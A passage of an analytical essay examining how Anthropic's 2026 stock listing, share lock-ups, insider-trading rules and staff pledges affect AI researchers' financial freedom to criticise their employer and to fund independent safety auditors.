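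Current and former staff had the same rights on the first day. This is a large improvement on OpenAI's share sales of early 2024, which capped how much former staff could sell at a lower level than for current staff. The lock-up itself therefore gives a researcher little reason to stay in her job. If later releases treat former staff as the first one did, a researcher who resigns waits for the same dates as everyone else and loses only her unvested equity.

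A listing also limits the company's power over individuals. Before a listing, managers could decide who took part in a tender offer. Once the lock-up ends, a critic can sell her shares on the stock exchange without asking anyone at Anthropic to find her a buyer.

If everyone in the group had sold the maximum allowed on the first day, they would have received about $26 billion at the offering price. Nobody outside the company yet knows how much they sold.

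### Ten million vested and ten million to come

Nina, another invented researcher, has $20 million of shares at the $83 offering price, half of them vested. The other half vests at $250,000 a month over 40 months. She sells as much as she can at each opportunity and pays 40% in tax. We assume that Anthropic publishes its 2026 results in March 2027, that the lock-up has ended completely by November 2027, and that shares vesting after the listing stay locked until then.

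| Date and share price | Sold so far, before tax | Cash after tax | Vested but locked | Unvested, lost if she resigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing day, $83 | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| March 2027, $83 | $4.5 million | $2.7 million | $6.5 million | $9.0 million |
| November 2027, $83 | $13.0 million | $7.8 million | None | $7.0 million |
| Day after listing, down 30% | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $6.3 million | $7.0 million |
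| March 2027, still down 30% | $3.45 million | $2.07 million | $4.55 million | $6.3 million |
| November 2027, still down 30% | $9.4 million | $5.64 million | None | $4.9 million |

On listing day Nina is worth $20 million on paper and has $600,000 to spend. The 10% might apply to her whole holding, because the locked-up securities at Anthropic include shares that staff have yet to receive under options and stock units. If it does, she can sell $2 million on the first day, twice what she could sell otherwise.

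If the share price holds steady, the listing frees her considerably, but mostly over the following year. Under the logarithmic formula, losing half of one's wealth is a loss of 0.69. Giving up her unvested shares after tax would be a loss of 2.40 on listing day, 1.10 in March and 0.43 in November, counting only cash as wealth. If we also count her locked shares, the loss starts at 0.69 and still ends at 0.43.

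The 30% fall reduces her paper fortune by $5.7 million but makes her slightly more willing to resign. The loss from forfeiting her unvested shares drops from 2.40 to 2.08 on the day after the listing, from 1.10 to 1.04 in March, and from 0.43 to 0.42 in November. Her cash and her remaining grant shrink together, except for the money from her first sale. However, the fall also reduces what she could spend on lawyers or a few years without a salary, from $7.8 million to $5.64 million.

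Tax can make a fall in the share price much worse. Suppose Nina's vested shares come from options that cost her almost nothing, and she exercises all of them on listing day. She owes $4 million in tax on the full $10 million, whatever happens to the price afterwards. If the price then falls by 30%, she ends up with about $3.3 million from those shares instead of $4.4 million, unless she can set the loss against other income. An employee who stays can avoid this by exercising only when she sells. If she resigns on listing day and her plan has the common 90-day deadline for exercising options, she may have to exercise before she can sell another 35% after the results.

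A fall of this size is quite plausible. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic's shares ended their second day of trading at $88.30, about 21% below their opening price. In *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, Pau reports that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who kept their shares. A researcher who wants the freedom to speak has good reason to sell on every permitted date, even if she expects the price to rise.

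### SpaceX and the staff of xAI

Researchers at xAI had their listing five months earlier, in June 2026, when the company's owner, SpaceX, went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion. Fore notes that Anthropic raised more money at a lower valuation.

In August, Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering itself, unlike SpaceX, and was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The draft prospectus Anthropic filed in October provided for some existing holders to sell. Selling in the offering gives early owners some cash immediately, while a long lock-up keeps the rest of their wealth tied to the share price.

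The value of an xAI researcher's shares depends on rockets and satellites as well as AI, so a warning about xAI's models should cost her less money than a similar warning would cost someone at Anthropic. SpaceX's listing also weakens its threat to bar people from tender offers, because they can sell their shares on the stock market. But the listing does not by itself cancel the right SpaceX had in 2024 to take back vested shares from someone it dismissed for cause.

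xAI is also a poor place to look for an effect of the listing on departures. At least half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, months before the listing, and some went to start companies of their own. No prominent resignation over safety appears to have followed in the months after June. A conventional six-month lock-up would run until December 2026, so some staff may have had little chance to sell in that time, although SpaceX may have allowed earlier sales.

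### Inside information

Even after a lock-up ends, staff at a listed company cannot always sell their shares. Most listed companies let ordinary employees trade only in the few weeks after the company reports its results. US law also forbids employees to trade on important nonpublic information about their employer.

Insider trading rules create a problem for a researcher who discovers a danger. Suppose Nina learns in March 2027 that tests of an unreleased model have gone badly wrong, and that investors would care. She cannot safely sell her shares until the news is public. If she publishes it herself, the price may fall before she can sell. If she reports it confidentially to a regulator, it may stay secret for years, and she would have to keep her shares until it came out. The stock market listing makes it easier for her to find a buyer than when the company was private, but what she knows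 can still prevent her from selling.

Employees can reduce this problem with a preset trading plan, known as a 10b5-1 plan after the SEC rule that allows it. An employee sets the dates, amounts and prices of her future sales while she has no important inside information. The sales can then go ahead whatever she learns later.

Anthropic considered requiring all its staff to sell shares through fixed plans after going public, according to 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese account of reporting in July 2026. That would be very unusual, since only 13% of the large US companies in the S&P 100 index required or encouraged even their directors and executives to trade solely through these plans. Anthropic had not decided in July and does not seem to have announced a decision since.

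Compulsory plans could help or hinder a dissenter. If Nina had set up a plan in January, her share sales would continue after she discovered the failed tests, and nobody could reasonably accuse her of selling because of them. But if she decided in April to resign and speak out in May, she could not bring forward sales planned for the autumn.

Anthropic's motives for using preset sales plans included spreading out sales, to avoid depressing the share price, and keeping information flowing inside the company. Dario Amodei gives staff long talks twice a month and writes to them frankly, and the more he shares, the more of them hold inside information. A company without preset plans might limit this by telling its staff less, and staff who knew less about a model would find fewer reasons to object to it. Continued access to information may therefore do more to support dissent than the freedom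 to sell shares at will.

### Votes, complaints and new grants

The listing has given Anthropic's employees some new ways to object. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that will choose most of the company's directors. Employees cannot outvote the founders with their ordinary shares, because the founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, but they could apparently refuse to join the founders in overriding the trust. Their votes on that question come from special stock that pays nothing, so a researcher who has sold all her ordinary shares could still take part while she works there.

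Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger of AI "quite a lot". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may now protect an employee who agrees and reports a particular statement as misleading, but probably not one who complains only that the document was too optimistic.

Companies that list usually register further shares for their staff plans with the SEC. *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for prospectuses, explains that staff can sell those shares on the market once they have vested and any lock-up has ended. Like grants at Google, these shares go almost directly from unvested to saleable. Once a share vests, it no longer gives the employer a hold over the employee, and the employer can restore that hold only by granting more.

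Suppose Anthropic grants Nina another $10 million in shares just before November 2027. If the share price holds steady, her unvested shares rise from $7 million to $17 million, and her loss from giving them up rises from 0.43 to 0.84. This reverses more than half of the freedom she had gained since March, although she has no less cash.

### The first sixteen days

On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo asked whether Anthropic's employees would leave. By 5 December no wave of departures had become public, and no prominent resignation over safety appears to have followed the listing. The company's best-known critics of 2026, Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon, had left in August and September, before the listing. This counts a little against the idea that money determines when committed critics speak.

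We cannot learn much more from only sixteen days. If 10% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees normally leave each year, about 23 would have left in that time even without the listing. If the listing doubled that number, outsiders could easily miss the extra 23 departures. If one in a hundred of those who leave criticizes the company publicly, we would expect 0.23 new critics in sixteen days. Even if the listing tripled that rate, the chance of seeing none would be about one in two.

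The timing also makes an early wave unlikely. Staff had been able to sell only a small part of their shares, and the research on earlier listings followed people for three to five years. Companies often ask staff to say little about the business in the weeks around a listing, because securities law restricts what companies may say to promote their shares, and some employees may take this as a reason to avoid criticism too.

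Staff can sell another 35% after the 2026 results, which will make it easier to find colleagues with similar cash but very different unvested grants. Outsiders could compare these colleagues only if Anthropic or its former employees disclosed individual holdings, which few have done.

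## Whether former employees' money pays for independent work

Someone who has sold millions of dollars of AI shares could pay other people to test models, investigate AI companies or campaign for regulation, which might achieve more than resigning. Several former OpenAI employees have founded organisations that do such work, and most publish some information about their funders.

### Organisations that former OpenAI staff founded

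Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The foundation's biggest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

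METR, which Beth Barnes runs, began as a project inside ARC, according to METR's short profile *Paul Christiano*. Its supporters include several foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, now heads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, whom it does not name. By September 2025 the fund had given $1.44 million and private donors another $3.05 million, according to the project's Manifund fundraising page, *AI Futures Project*. Kokotajlo's OpenAI units were worth about $2 million at most, so selling them all, even tax-free, would have covered less than half of the total.

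Kokotajlo's willingness to lose those units may have helped raise the rest of the money. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who signed the 2024 letter, made what he called a token donation. One reason he gave for thinking the project could win public attention was Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower who had tried to give up a lot of money.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent safety audits. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The named funders were mostly foundations, investors and Coefficient Giving. AVERI had also received gifts from current and former employees of the leading AI companies, none of them executives, but it did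 not state the amounts.

Ordinary philanthropy appears to have paid for most of this work, and none of the four founders is known to have used AI shares to fund an organisation. But two of the philanthropists, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn, a Skype co-founder, provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money.

Former employees' wealth may also help non-profits by letting researchers accept lower pay, which no list of donors would show. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, especially as AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year at an AI company or $300,000 at a non-profit. If she already has $10 million, she may well choose the non-profit, and it saves as much as if she had donated $700,000 a year. However, AI companies'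 share grants, which made her rich, also raise the cost of hiring anyone who isn't rich yet.

### Pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic encourages its staff to give shares to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of them take part in the company's donation programme. Their gifts are one of several sources of charitable money linked to Anthropic. All of these sources consist of stock, so the amounts move with the share price.

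| Source of the money | Amount promised | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; dates and recipients undecided |
| Other staff | About $23 billion at $95 a share | Most holders could not yet sell or give away the bulk of their shares |
| Anthropic's match for staff gifts | About $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on what staff give |
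| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, worth $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Shares transferred to a fund the company owns; no timetable for grants |

The news site TechCrunch estimated both the staff pledges and Anthropic's match. At the offering price, the pledges are worth about $20 billion, roughly 9% of the $232 billion that staff held. Anthropic adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of 2.3 shares per pledged share, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from longer-serving employees.

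These terms make giving far more attractive than paying for one's own independent work. Nina, the invented researcher with $20 million of Anthropic shares, would keep $600,000 after tax if she sold $1 million of them. If she instead gave those shares away and qualified for the three-to-one match, charities would get $4 million. But she couldn't live on that money while she was out of work. Many employees give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. US tax law penalises such a fund for paying its donor a salary. A large pledge therefore leaves a potential dissenter with less to fall back on. If the match is open only to current staff, it also gives her a reason to stay until she has made her gifts.

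Donor-advised funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year, so an employee can donate to one long before any working charity receives the money.

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it in October using the latest private share price. Less than a month later, its value at the offering price was more than $30 billion higher. Dario Amodei has written that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", as Fore reports, but the pledge covers only the wealth. Each founder can give away 98% of the shares he or she held at the listing and still help decide how the founders' controlling votes are cast. The founders also run the company, so their money is poorly suited to funding people whose job is to check on it.

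How much OpenAI's current and former staff have given under its own share donation rules does not appear to be public.

### What staff have paid so far

Few actual gifts from Anthropic's staff are on record. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animal welfare, has received about $100,000 and $50,000 from employees and is discussing gifts worth millions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*. By March 2026 employees had also given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, three of whom favour AI safety rules, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

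Together these gifts come to about $24 for every $1 million that staff have pledged. The true figure must be higher, since many donors give privately. Most staff also could not yet give most of their shares. The recorded gifts also show that AI staff don't always give to AI causes. Many of Anthropic's employees have links to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give wherever money does the most good. For some of them, that means malaria nets or animal welfare.

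The companies have given more than their staff are known to have given. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is about a hundred times what employees gave the four politicians. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic barred the group from using the first $20 million to influence federal elections. OpenAI put about £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million that other companies, governments and charities also support (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the terms). Each company chose the recipient, so the gifts are little evidence of what its staff would pay for.

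Staff pledges could still transform a field this small. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, received a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to its *Our funding*. One-thousandth of what Anthropic's staff have pledged would pay for a grant that size.

Observers disagree about whether they will give the money soon. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes Adam Nash, who runs a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, predicting that young AI workers will give quickly. Nash's company gains if they do. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects more urgency than in earlier booms, but notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

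### Companies and houses

Many people who leave AI companies start businesses instead, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, Andrew Ho and Ilya Sutskever did. A founder like Ho, who hopes to sell to AI laboratories, has a new reason to stay on good terms with them, even if none employs him.

Others buy homes. Some Anthropic employees did so months before the listing, using their expected shares as financial backing, according to a New York Times report that Kanchwala summarises. San Francisco's median house price had reached $2.39 million by October 2026. If the share price holds steady, Nina will have $2.7 million in cash by March 2027, so a house at that price would use nearly all of it. An employee who borrows against shares she cannot yet sell is in a worse position, because a fall in the share price could leave her with a debt she can repay only by keeping her job.

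### Reviewers whose donors work for the company

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models. The new version recommends that AI companies pay independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as potential reviewers and could become a major source of donations to the reviewers' organisations. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still get much of its income from people who own them.

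A non-profit that criticises its donors' company probably risks more from offending them than from lowering the share price. Suppose it receives $5 million a year in equal gifts from ten Anthropic employees, and its criticism lowers the company's share price by 5%. If the gifts shrink in proportion, it loses $250,000 a year. If two of the ten donors take offence and stop giving, it loses $1 million a year. A general collapse in AI shares would reduce gifts much more, but it would affect friendly and critical groups alike.

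The cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised large sums to effective altruist groups before it collapsed in 2022, and some recipients had to return grants. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that Anthropic money would not carry that risk, because employees earned their shares legitimately. A crash would reduce future gifts, but recipients could keep what they had already received.

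Organisations have dealt with the conflict of interest in very different ways.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No cash, but free use of models | None from current staff of leading companies |
| AVERI | No cash, but free credits for using models | Accepted from people who are not executives |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | None from leading developers | None at present |
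| Epoch AI | Accepted | Unclear |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Unclear | No published policy in March 2026 |

The entry on AVERI's credits comes from TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Free credits also make an auditor dependent on the company providing them, which could stop if it dislikes the auditor's findings.

METR has become stricter about taking money from AI company employees. In her appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that it would accept gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and together provided less than half its funding. On a budget of $10 million, that would have allowed almost $5 million from people whose employers METR assesses. By March 2026 it had turned down some donations to protect its impartiality. It now refuses all gifts from current employees of the leading companies,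 a rule it adopted as those employees were becoming rich enough to be significant donors.

METR's rule doesn't mention former employees, so a researcher who wants to pay for METR's work may have to resign first. Resigning removes only part of the conflict of interest, since a former employee may still hold millions of dollars of shares in the company METR is testing.

Companies also have ties other than money to the people who might check them. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has appointed Christiano to its board. He no longer has any role at METR.

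### Criticism of the donors' own employers

Sceptics expect staff to pay for safety work that makes their employer look responsible and to avoid funding groups that want it to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. She has a stake in the dispute, and the funder could have had other reasons to turn her down. A spokesperson has said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Coefficient Giving has conceded that it provides too large a share of the field's money and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

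The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's staff will tend to fund similar things because they share friends, information, advisers and an interest in the company's success. It accepts that some will disagree, just as employees of drug companies often give to groups that criticise the drug industry, but its prediction requires only a strong common tendency. Government funding counteracts that tendency, and METR already receives some.

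The recorded political gifts fit the prediction fairly well. Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, also backed two of the politicians whom Anthropic employees supported, Alex Bores and Valerie Foushee. These employees were supporting regulation that their employer broadly favoured, so the gifts are hardly dissent. No large gift from Anthropic staff to PauseAI, or to any other group that campaigns against the company, appears to be public.

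But recipients sometimes publish things their funders may not like. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, printed Elmore's accusation in its article on Anthropic's money and asked whether Coefficient Giving had too much influence.

The gifts to AVERI are the best evidence that AI company staff will pay for scrutiny of their own employers. Brundage described the donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. In the bond model, such a gift lets someone with a large unvested grant dissent with little risk of losing the grant, because her employer is unlikely to find out. She gives up only the money she donates. But the auditor still has to discover what she already knows, unless she also takes the risk of sharing it.
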